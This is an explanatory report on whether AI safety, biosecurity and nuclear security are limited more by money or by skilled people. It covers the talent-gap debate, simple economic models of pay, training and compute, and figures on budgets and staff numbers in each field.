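# Money, people and room for funding in AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear security

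## The three fields and the claim that people, not money, are the limit

AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear security aim to prevent very large disasters. Foundations, individual donors, governments and companies fund this work, and a donor choosing among the fields has to ask what another million dollars would achieve in each. Since about 2015, many people in AI safety have argued that it would achieve less than one might expect in their field, which they say is short of suitable people, not money. If they are right, a talented person does more good by joining the field than by donating to it, and a large new fortune will do little until somebody trains the staff to use it.

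AI safety covers technical research, policy work and advocacy that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes mostly small grants, has funded such work. Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, gave the example of a $200,000 grant to David Krueger for computing resources and researchers' stipends at a new alignment group in Cambridge. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.

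People in biosecurity try to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous pandemics, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. A donor might pay a microbiologist to look for unfamiliar viruses in a city's wastewater. Nuclear security, in the broad sense, includes arms control, nuclear weapons policy and the protection of nuclear material. A donor might pay a think tank analyst to work out how inspectors could check whether a country has kept to a limit on warheads.

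### From a dollar to a lower risk

If money lowers a risk, it does so in steps. It pays for staff and their equipment. The staff produce something: research papers, trained newcomers, a draft law, a detection system. Some of that output then changes what governments, companies or laboratories do, and the danger shrinks a little. Written as a product:

risk reduction per dollar = (staff per dollar) × (output per member of staff) × (risk reduction per unit of output)

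A weakness at any step lowers the overall result. The first factor is close to zero if a field cannot find anyone to hire, however valuable the work would have been, and the last is close to zero if a full team writes papers that nobody uses. The debate over people and money is about the first two factors, but donors care about all three, and most of the evidence does not cover the third.

For example, MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has a good record of turning money into staff. The Long-Term Future Fund gave an early version of it $316,000. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of what organisations and training programmes had published over roughly three years, MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. However, some of those people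 might have entered the field without the programme.

Policy work is even harder to judge. A grantmaker (someone who finds, assesses and recommends projects for a funder) told the same survey's author that feedback in political advocacy is weak and slow, and that advocates often disagree strongly about which of their own actions helped.

Progress in preventing rare events is also hard to measure. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and a programme cuts that to 0.9%, which would be a large achievement. The chance of ten years without the catastrophe then rises from 90.4% to 91.4%. Nobody could detect that change by observing a single decade, so funders rely on outputs they can count and on their own judgement of how much each one matters.

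### What it means to be short of people, or of money

A field is talent-constrained when one more worker with a needed skill would bring much more progress than their salary would bring as general funding. Benjamin Todd proposed roughly this test in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), published by 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit he founded, which advises people on careers that do good. Todd added that money can always buy some talent at some price. In a talent-constrained field, hiring is slow and expensive because employers must offer unusually high pay or wait years while newcomers train.

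A field is funding-constrained when suitable people and sound projects stand idle for lack of money. An entry on the EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* sets the two conditions side by side with a pair of imaginary organisations, each with ten staff. One has $5m a year and has tried to hire for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1m, which barely covers its costs, and has had to turn away several able people who wrote in asking for work. (The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Much of the argument over talent and funding has taken place there.)

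80,000 Hours later used a looser test: an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a job there would contribute more by taking it than by working elsewhere and donating. This test can give a different result from Todd's first one. Suppose a worker costs $100,000 a year and produces as much as a $115,000 donation would. Their output is only 15% above their salary, so the organisation is hardly talent-constrained by Todd's test. But if the worker could have donated only $10,000 a year from another job, the $15,000 net gain from hiring them is larger, and the organisation passes the second test. Some of the disagreement about whether AI safety is short of talent comes from switching between tests like these.

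Room for more funding is the extra money that an organisation or field could spend before its results fall below a stated standard. The amount depends on the standard, so when a fund raises its bar for grants, its room shrinks even if the applicants stay the same. Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can use well in a given period, which depends on its people, managers and institutions. A field can have a lot of room for more funding but little absorptive capacity if worthwhile projects are planned and nobody is free to run them this year.

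A shortage of people in a field does not mean that every capable applicant will find a job, as AI safety shows. Many of its research fellowships, the short training programmes through which most newcomers enter, accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026. Yet MATS Research, after 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. An employer with no supervisor to spare hires only juniors who can work without one. It can therefore reject hundreds of able applicants while a senior post stays unfilled, and extra money for junior salaries would change little. Hiring one more senior researcher might allow it to open several junior jobs.

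### How the claim arose

At first, the obvious shortage was money. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalled that around 2012 there were plenty of interested people but hardly any funds, and that salaries at his own organisation were about £15,000 a year. By 2015 large donors had arrived, and his essay on talent gaps used AI safety as an example. Elon Musk had given $10m for research, and the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had added about $1m, which it estimated would cover the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other wealthy funders who were willing to pay but saw too few researchers to support.

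Readers took the phrase "talent gaps" further than he had meant. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job* mentions a job seeker who had assumed that a generally capable person would find work in effective altruism fairly easily. In 2018, 80,000 Hours published a correction, *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, which replaced "talent" with specific skills and warned that organisations may be short of both money and skills, or of neither.

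The surplus of money looked largest in 2021. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46bn to the movement, while grants were about $420m a year. He illustrated the surplus with figures he called semi-invented. If $50bn yields 2% a year forever, it provides $1bn annually. Employing 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $225m a year, leaving $775m and nobody to spend it on.

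About $16.5bn of the $46bn belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reported in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* that money had replaced people as the limit within a month or two, though he relied mostly on word of mouth. The Long-Term Future Fund wanted to spend $6.2m over six months and expected to receive $2.1m. It had also raised its bar for grants twice since the collapse, so the gap would have been wider under its old standard. 80,000 Hours (2023) dropped founding new projects from its list of priority careers, partly because funding had changed and partly because so many new projects had already started.

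Todd's formula would not have predicted this shortage. Without the FTX money his tally comes to $29.6bn, which at 2% still yields about $590m a year, far more than the $225m wage bill. Falling share prices were part of the reason, but the larger reason is that donors were spending about 1% of their committed wealth a year, and money they intend to give eventually does not help a researcher whose grant application fails. The shortage also eased quickly. By 13 September 2023 the fund had raised about $1.1m, which a matching offer from Open Philanthropy tripled, and Linch no longer considered it very short of money for that half-year.

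In 2026 the claim that people, not money, are the limit came back, this time about grantmakers. Coefficient Giving expects to grant around $1bn for AI work this year from Good Ventures, its main funding partner, and a stock market listing by the AI company Anthropic could bring in much more money.

### Four answers to the same question

Those who hold that people are the limit point to the time it takes to train an expert. Todd argued in 2015 that AI safety research required years of preparation and interested few people, so higher salaries would not help much. By contrast, any donor can fill a funding gap once somebody identifies it. In 2021 he said he would prefer a well-suited person for a leading role (a research lead, a founder, a grantmaker) to a new donor unless the donor gave more than $3m a year, and often more than $10m. For supporting roles he gave a range of $400,000 to $4m.

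These are one well-placed man's guesses, and he said they depended enormously on how well the person fitted the job. From his organisation's job board, he also estimated that there were about 240 supporting vacancies a year for perhaps 1,000 early-career people who wanted one. With about four seekers for each post, the average seeker can't be worth millions. The high values apply only to someone who is much better than the next candidate, or who takes a post that would otherwise stay empty.

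The case that money is the limit rests partly on what happened in 2023 and partly on timing. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, since American politicians are forming their positions on AI now and early projects need money before the large fortunes arrive. Coefficient Giving itself has argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that total spending is still too low, and that new funders could back organisations that Good Ventures is not well placed to support. Even a billion dollars from one source can therefore leave whole kinds of work unfunded, such as political campaigns that the main funder won't support.

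A third group thinks the limit is the people who stand between the money and the work, such as grantmakers and managers. Julian Hazell, who made AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving before he moved to another foundation, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make such grants. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* appealed for more of them, and the foundation had to extend its deadline because too few people applied. When a reader asked why bright young applicants could not fill the gap, Hazell answered that the jobs called for relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years' experience. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* adds that much of the new money may take years to reach projects. Managers matter too, because a good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers.

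The sources for this claim have an interest in it. Coefficient Giving's appeal is a job advertisement, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. But the claim has some support from a time when it was inconvenient to make. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was asking the public for money, and a commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that the fund was short of it. One of the fund's managers replied that the fund had also been short of grantmaking capacity since at least early 2022, and that this shortage had grown worse. The fund was therefore short of money and grantmakers at the same time.

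The last position is that whether people or money are the limit depends on the field and the role. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, an essay from 2018, compared causes and found that the gaps in money and talent varied widely between them. Within AI safety, the situation in 2026 looks just as uneven, with many junior researchers, few senior ones, few programmes that train operations staff, and almost no published evidence about what policy organisations need. Todd, who did most to spread the general claim, allowed for a difference between fields in a 2021 footnote. He wrote that biosecurity already had a community of conventional specialists, so funders could turn money into progress there even though few effective altruists worked in the area. AI safety had no such community, and spending took longer to get going. By that reasoning, nuclear security should resemble biosecurity more than AI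 safety, because it has a decades-old professional community of diplomats, weapons scientists and inspectors, provided those specialists have not retired or left for lack of pay.

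## What economics predicts when money grows faster than the supply of people

Doubling a field's budget doubles its staff only if enough suitable people will take the new jobs at the old pay. Otherwise employers bid against each other, and part of the new money goes to higher salaries for people already in the field. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from the identity that spending on researchers equals their number times their average wage. If the number of researchers is fixed, every extra dollar goes to higher wages. Three simple models show how much of the new money goes to higher pay, how quickly a field can train enough people to end the shortage, and whether equipment can replace people. The figures in the worked examples are illustrative.

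### How a bigger budget splits between pay and headcount

The split depends on the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage by which the number of available workers rises when pay rises by 1%. Let L be the number of workers, w their pay, e the elasticity and A a constant that reflects the size of the field:

L = A·w^e

Spending on staff is w·L, which equals A·w^(1+e). If a donor multiplies that spending by g, pay rises by a factor of g^(1/(1+e)) and headcount by a factor of g^(e/(1+e)).

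Suppose a field employs 100 people at $100,000 each and its budget doubles from $10m to $20m. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, the field ends up with 126 people on about $159,000 each. Raises for the original 100 take $5.9m of the extra $10m, so each additional person in effect costs about $385,000. With an elasticity of 2, the field ends up with 159 people on about $126,000 each, and each additional person in effect costs about $170,000.

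A donor deciding how to spend the next dollar needs to know the cost of one more worker, which in this model is w(1 + 1/e). At the starting salary of $100,000, that is $300,000 when e is 0.5 and $150,000 when e is 2. Average cost, the budget divided by headcount, is $100,000 in both cases, so it can make expanding a field look a third as expensive as it is. The model assumes that everyone gets the same pay. An employer who can offer newcomers more without raising existing salaries will spend less on raises.

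*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) looked for this effect in US survey data on scientists' wages. Most research spending is salaries, and Goolsbee judged the supply of research workers to be "quite inelastic", so a significant fraction of any increase in government funding went straight into higher pay. He concluded that conventional estimates of what research funding achieves may therefore be 30 to 50% too high. That range is the possible overestimate of the benefits, not the share of the money that went into pay. The Forbes ASAP article *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reported that most of the money had gone to salaries, a stronger claim than Goolsbee's own summary makes.

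The same article reports that aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose work depended on defence money, gained from it, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This makes his result more convincing, because a general rise in engineers' pay would not produce that pattern.

Romer reports that federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP between 1980 and 1984, and that Goolsbee estimated this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. The formula then gives supply elasticities of about 0.7 and 1.1, which would mean that roughly half of the growth went into pay. The calculation is rough because it treats federal research as the only source of demand for both professions. If total spending on physicists rose by less than 11%, their supply was even less elastic.

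Goolsbee also argued that the higher wages crowded out private research, since companies with no government money had to pay them too. The same could happen if one large foundation raises salaries and smaller charities have to match them. However, a US Congressional Budget Office working paper, *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each extra federal dollar of nondefence research brings 25 cents more research spending from other sources. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Goolsbee saw his strongest effects in defence, and because a company that pays more for the same engineers also records higher research spending.

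There is also good evidence that extra funding produces results. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) studied large postwar changes in five US agencies' budgets and found that more nondefence research funding raised innovation and business productivity in the long run. Higher pay can contribute to this by drawing more people into science, though slowly. Campbell and colleagues reproduce later estimates by the same two economists, in which the number of researchers peaks about five years after a funding increase and then falls, while the number of new science and engineering doctorates barely changes until about year six and peaks around year ten.

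The elasticity therefore depends on how long people have had to respond. If it were 0.5 in the first years and 2 after a decade, a permanent doubling of the budget would first raise pay by 59%, then leave it 26% above its old level once newcomers had finished their training. If the donor left after five years, those newcomers would finish training after the money was gone. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) studied the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health budget and recommended smooth growth for this reason.

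Supply also responds more slowly when students cannot see what a career pays. Romer had an assistant request application material from 60 leading US graduate programmes in science and engineering. None gave figures on graduates' salaries, whereas seven of ten business schools included them in their application packets. Much of the response also came from abroad. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of US citizens earning doctorates in these subjects each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of noncitizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Employers that can hire only citizens therefore miss the more responsive part of the supply, which matters for nuclear security because US defence laboratories reserve critical research tasks for citizens.

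These figures describe whole national professions. A field with a few hundred or a few thousand staff can recruit from much larger neighbours, as AI safety can from machine learning and biosecurity from public health, so its supply of people with general skills should be more elastic than Goolsbee's results suggest. But the supply of people who have already led an alignment team or negotiated a warhead inspection may have an elasticity close to zero for years.

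### How fast a field can train its own seniors

The pay model assumes that everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one, which is not true of junior AI safety researchers. If a shortage of supervisors is holding up their hiring, the number of juniors hired depends on how fast the field can add senior researchers.

Suppose each senior trains m juniors at a time, training takes T years, and a fraction r of the juniors stay on as seniors. After T years, each original senior has become 1 + m·r seniors, so the fastest possible growth is:

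annual growth = (1 + m·r)^(1/T) − 1

If each senior trains three juniors over three years and half of those juniors stay, 100 seniors become 250 in three years, which is growth of about 36% a year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Highest annual growth | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None (three juniors, three years, half stay) | 36% | 7.5 |
| One junior per senior | 14% | 17.0 |
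| Six juniors per senior | 59% | 5.0 |
| A quarter stay | 21% | 12.3 |
| Three quarters stay | 48% | 5.9 |
| Training takes two years | 58% | 5.0 |
| Training takes five years | 20% | 12.6 |
| Only half of seniors teach | 21% | 12.3 |
| 10% of seniors leave each year | 31% | 8.6 |

Keeping three quarters of trainees instead of half adds more growth than taking a fourth junior, which would raise the ceiling only to 44%. Funders can also improve retention fairly directly by paying for the jobs that trainees move into. Training time is harder to shorten. A funder could pay for research managers or cover a mentor's other duties, but people become senior partly by seeing several projects through, including some that fail.

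Real fields will grow more slowly than the 36% ceiling, which requires every new senior to take three juniors at once. If each senior instead takes one new junior a year, building up to a full group of three, growth falls to about 30%. Seniors who supervise at full capacity also do less research of their own, so a field that expands as fast as it can may produce less research while it grows. For comparison, US universities raised their annual output of science and engineering doctorates from 12,500 to 19,000 between 1986 and 1995, or about 5% a year, according to Romer's figures. These are new doctorates rather than senior staff, but they show how slowly an established training system can expand.

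The quickest way past the ceiling is to recruit seniors from elsewhere. If the field of 100 seniors also hired 20 experienced outsiders a year, it would have 310 after three years, a growth rate of 46% a year. The same 20 outsiders would add only about one percentage point to the growth of a field with 1,000 seniors. Recruiting from outside therefore helps a small field most, provided the newcomers can supervise without long retraining. Todd's remark that biosecurity already had conventional specialists fits this model, because funders there could hire supervisors instead of waiting to train them.

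If a field's budget doubles in a year while its senior staff grow by 36%, it has 47% more money per senior staff member. The extra money can go to higher pay, more juniors per supervisor, reserves, or things other than people.

### Whether equipment can replace researchers

How much a field gains from buying equipment depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Economists often use a production function in which this elasticity is constant. For research that uses computing power K and researchers N:

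Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is research output, a is the weight on computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, researchers and computing power can largely replace one another. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the gains from adding more of the other. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so economists use its limit, Y = K^a·N^(1−a).

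If σ = 0.5 and the weights are equal, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/K + 1/N). When both inputs are 1, output is also 1. As K grows, 1/K shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 2, so even unlimited computing power can at most double output if the number of researchers stays the same.

| Computing power | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
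| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

The three columns hardly differ for a doubling, so a funder who wants to add a few more graphics processors per researcher need not know σ. A good estimate matters for a funder who hopes to make up for missing people with a hundredfold increase. The ceiling on output is also very sensitive to σ. At 0.8, where computing power and researchers still count as complements, unlimited computing power could raise output sixteenfold.

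The evidence on σ is weak. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes σ is 1 in its main model and warns that the best investment plan would include more scientists if they proved harder to replace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies minimise costs, and so buy more computing per researcher as it gets cheaper relative to salaries. In this method, σ is the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

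Their two models gave contradictory answers. The first compares raw computing power with staff and gave 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily. The second counts the experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, because small tests may not tell researchers enough. It gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. The answers differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell, so each large experiment became more expensive.

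Both estimates use only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research computing as on training its models. That assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments constant throughout the data. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Both estimates also concern the development of new AI models at rich companies, whereas some safety researchers study existing models and need much less computing, and many policy jobs need almost none.

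In the other two fields, the equipment might be a sequencing machine for monitoring wastewater or a sensor for monitoring a stored warhead. Romer argued that paying for equipment directly is a much cheaper way to increase it than subsidising whole research budgets. Campbell and colleagues estimate that 54% of federal nondefence research money goes to labour and 46% to everything else, including buildings and supplies. A large part of a research budget can therefore grow without new staff, but the extra output will be small if σ is low. AI assistants may change this, because a funder could increase N by buying computing power if an assistant could do a researcher's job.

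### Absorptive capacity, for firms and for fields

Management research separately developed the idea that an organisation can take in only so much at once. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who had learned the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. A firm's capacity is also more than the sum of its employees' abilities, since knowledge has to reach the people who can use it. Capacity builds up over time, so a firm that neglects an area early may be unable to catch up later.

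*Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that more than 10,000 publications cited the idea over the next two decades, applying it in many areas of organisation research. For a field such as AI safety, the term refers to absorbing money instead of knowledge. Unlike a company, a field also has no management that can move people and information between its parts, and its donors judge results by their own standards, not by profit. Cohen and Levinthal's data concern companies' research spending, so a donor cannot use them to predict how quickly a field will use a grant.

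Two of their arguments still seem useful by analogy. The first is that a few good gatekeepers, staff who monitor outside developments and translate them for colleagues, will not be enough if the colleagues lack the background to follow. Grantmakers are in a similar position, because hiring more of them achieves little where no organisation is ready to use a grant. The second is that capacity takes years to build and depends on what came before. If so, a donor who expects a large fortune in 2028 has a reason to pay for supervisors and managers in 2026, even if some of them have too little to do at first.

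### What each model would look like in the data

If the supply of people is inelastic, pay should rise soon after a funding increase and headcount should lag behind. Employers the funder doesn't support should lose staff or raise salaries. Anyone with figures for both staff spending and headcount can estimate e, because the logarithm of the growth factor for headcount divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for spending equals e/(1+e). A field whose staff spending rose by 50% and headcount by 40% would have an elasticity of nearly 5, with pay per person up only about 7%. If that field also had able applicants out of work, it would be funding-constrained. The calculation fails where pay rose for some other reason, such as AI companies competing for the same researchers.

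A shortage of mentors would lead to a gap between senior and junior pay, more applicants for each training place, and more juniors per supervisor. The number of senior people should also grow at a similar rate whether funding is high or low. If a lack of money were limiting growth instead, experienced people would be willing to supervise but there would be no budget for trainees. Training programmes' records of how many fellows each mentor takes could replace the assumed figure of three.

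One way to judge substitution is to track the share of research budgets spent on computing as its price falls. The share should rise if σ is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. This test is informative only if the work itself stays the same, and at the large AI companies it has changed.

Low absorptive capacity should leave donors with money they have promised but not yet spent. But some delay is normal even in a field with plenty of staff. Campbell and colleagues estimate that US agencies spend about three quarters of a nondefence research appropriation in the first two years and take up to seven years to spend it all. NASA's deep space programme spends nearly 60% in the first year, while the National Science Foundation's basic research account spends less than 20%. A foundation that still holds most of a new commitment after twelve months may therefore be no slower than the National Science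 Foundation.

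## Budgets and headcounts in the three fields

Estimating how well a field turns money into staff requires its budget and headcount over several years. Rough figures for both exist for AI safety. Biosecurity and nuclear security have spending figures but apparently no field-wide headcount, and the largest spending figures mostly cover vaccines, disease surveillance or warheads. Only part of that spending makes a catastrophe less likely.

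### How many people work on AI safety

The usual source for the number of people working in AI safety is Stephen McAleese, who has published two estimates. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), a unit in which two half-time workers count as one. About 300 did technical research, and 100 did other work such as policy. In September 2025 he raised the total to about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

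McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations. He then checked each one's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he called an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on AI safety. His list has about 70 technical organisations and nearly 50 others. The largest entries include the UK AI Security Institute, with 75 people across both categories, the European AI Office, with 50, and Anthropic, with 40.

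Several readers thought McAleese had undercounted company and university staff. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, said the method really counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. McAleese had estimated that the group had 10 technical staff, and the reader put the number at 18. Another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A third noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising with each revision and inferred that the current one was 50 to 100% too low.

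There are also overcounts, mostly in policy. McAleese counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there guessed that only a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The overcounts and undercounts partly cancel, so the total is more reliable than either half.

Growth from 400 to 1,100 people in three years works out to about 40% a year, but part of the increase may come from a longer list of organisations. McAleese did not publish a corrected total for 2022. The organisations on his 2025 list that already existed in 2022 account for 370 to 400 technical staff (a range because he entered one group twice) and about 290 others. That would put the field at 660 to 690 people in 2022 and its growth since then at under 20% a year.

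This revision probably overcorrects, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its 2025 size. He gives Google DeepMind, for example, 30 safety staff in every year from 2010. If each technical organisation had grown by a constant number each year, from one person to its 2025 size, his list would give only about 160 technical staff in 2022, far fewer than the 300 he counted at the time. His original count is therefore the better guide for technical staff, and it implies that their number doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year. The fivefold rise in other staff is harder to believe, because the 2022 figure of 100 was too low unless the policy groups that existed then have since tripled in size.

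In spring 2026 a reader of Coefficient Giving's appeal for grantmakers extrapolated McAleese's figures to about 1,400 people. One of the foundation's grantmakers, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that this was probably an underestimate because it again missed people in company laboratories and universities.

### Money for AI safety has grown much faster than staff

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the field), and is on track to commit over $1bn in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that the foundation directed just over $1bn to all its causes in 2025, including global health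 and farm animal welfare.

The AI grants have therefore grown about sixfold in two years. The field's staff would only have doubled in that time, even at the fastest growth rate McAleese's figures allow. The two numbers are not directly comparable, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that funding is growing faster than staff. The grants are commitments, and some cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will receive more than $70m over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68m over three. Some of the money will buy computing power. Coefficient Giving is also only one funder, so part of the increase may replace money that grantees used to get elsewhere.

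Still, $1bn divided among 1,400 people is about $700,000 each, and many of those people are paid by companies or governments. The foundation says it encourages grantees to budget for more computing and for higher salaries to compete for top talent. Some of the new money will therefore go to higher pay, as expected under the model of inelastic supply, though the grant totals do not show how much.

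Governments employ at least 135 of the 1,100 people McAleese counts, at UK AISI, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They also fund outside researchers. UK AISI, for example, supports the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems.

Companies' spending on their own safety teams is the largest unknown. McAleese puts the technical staff of these teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta at about 90 in total, which is probably too low, and their salaries and computing costs are likely to be well above the field's average. Companies give little to outsiders by comparison. The fund that leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023 holds just over $10m, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

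### Biosecurity money depends on what counts as biosecurity

Most biosecurity money comes from governments, and most of it also serves ordinary public health. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a 2024 estimate funded by Coefficient Giving, puts philanthropic spending at about $1bn a year and US government spending at $24.3bn in 2023. It puts spending by all governments at up to $100bn, assuming that roughly 1% of their public health spending goes to biosecurity. The author thinks this total could easily be twice the true number.

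The author spent about 40 hours on the project and estimated philanthropy at $500m to $2bn, with 70% confidence. Readers found mistakes, and one noticed that the original version treated a five-year, $88.2bn White House request as a single year's budget. This made the US government appear to provide about 90% of the world's public spending on biosecurity. The corrected share is about a quarter.

Four institutions provide most of the philanthropic money: the Wellcome Trust ($370m), the Gates Foundation ($330m), the vaccine coalition CEPI ($180m) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation ($110m). They mostly support disease surveillance, vaccines and research into how pathogens cause illness. Only about 4%, or roughly $40m, goes to areas that the author links directly to global catastrophic biological risks, such as bioweapons or screening orders for synthetic DNA. This division is too sharp, as the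 author admits, because a vaccine developed for influenza may also help against an engineered virus, and a better sequencing machine can detect both.

The 4% figure is now out of date. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30m in 2024 to $65m in 2025 and had passed $150m by about September 2026. If other funders' giving had stayed the same, the share aimed at catastrophic risks would now be nearer 15%.

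The most recent breakdown of US public money that separates biosecurity from general health is for 2012. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, cites an estimate that the federal government spent about $5.6bn on civilian biosecurity that year, with less than 10% going to programmes devoted only to biosecurity. The same proportion of the $24.3bn for 2023 would be less than $2.4bn, but the comparison is loose because the 2023 figure includes defence spending.

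### Nuclear security: billions for weapons, millions for private work

*Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl 2023), a guide for donors published by the advisory organisation Founders Pledge, estimates that nuclear philanthropy averaged about $47m a year between 2014 and 2020. The MacArthur Foundation, which has since left the field, supplied about $15m of that. Funding varied widely from year to year. Yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of grants, rose from $45.9m in 2016 to $83.7m in 2018 and then fell to $27.2m in 2021, as listed in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?*

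Carnegie Corporation (2025) has since announced that a group of funders will provide up to $10.2m for work on nuclear dangers, including up to $4m of Carnegie's own over two years. Carnegie describes itself as the largest remaining philanthropic funder in the area, with more than $160m in grants over four decades. That averages only about $4m a year, before adjusting for inflation.

Governments spend far more on the weapons themselves. Truthout's *Report: Global Nuclear Weapons Spending Surpassed $100 Billion Last Year* (2025) covers an annual survey that puts US spending at $56.8bn in 2024 and the total for all nine nuclear-armed states at over $100bn. This money maintains, modernises and expands arsenals. A little of it may make accidents or theft less likely, but counting it alongside philanthropy as safety funding would be misleading.

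A closer match is Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US programme that private grants helped to create and that helped to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. Ruhl reports that the government spent over $5bn on it between 1992 and 2005, or roughly $360m a year. That yearly sum is many times what private donors give now, but less than 1% of current annual US spending on its arsenal.

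| Field | What the figure covers | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | One foundation's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | over $1bn | 2026, expected | Coefficient Giving |
| AI safety | Joint fund of AI developers and donors, excluding companies' own teams | over $10m in total | since late 2023 | Frontier Model Forum |
| AI safety | Staff of three government bodies | 135 FTEs | September 2025 | McAleese |
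| AI safety | Staff of all listed organisations | about 1,100 FTEs | September 2025 | McAleese |
| Biosecurity | All philanthropy, including vaccines and drug-resistant infections | about $1bn a year | early 2020s | *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* |
| Biosecurity | One foundation's grants | over $150m | 2026, to about September | Coefficient Giving |
| Biosecurity | US government, broadly defined | $24.3bn | 2023 | *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* |
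| Biosecurity | US civilian programmes devoted only to biosecurity | under $0.6bn | 2012 | GiveWell |
| Nuclear security | All philanthropy | $27.2m | 2021 | *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* |
| Nuclear security | US nuclear weapons, not risk reduction | $56.8bn | 2024 | Truthout |
| Nuclear security | US programme to secure and dismantle post-Soviet weapons | over $5bn in total | 1992–2005 | Ruhl |

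### What private money does beside large public budgets

A foundation with $30m can add little to a government programme that costs billions, but it can pay for things the government will not do, or will not do yet.

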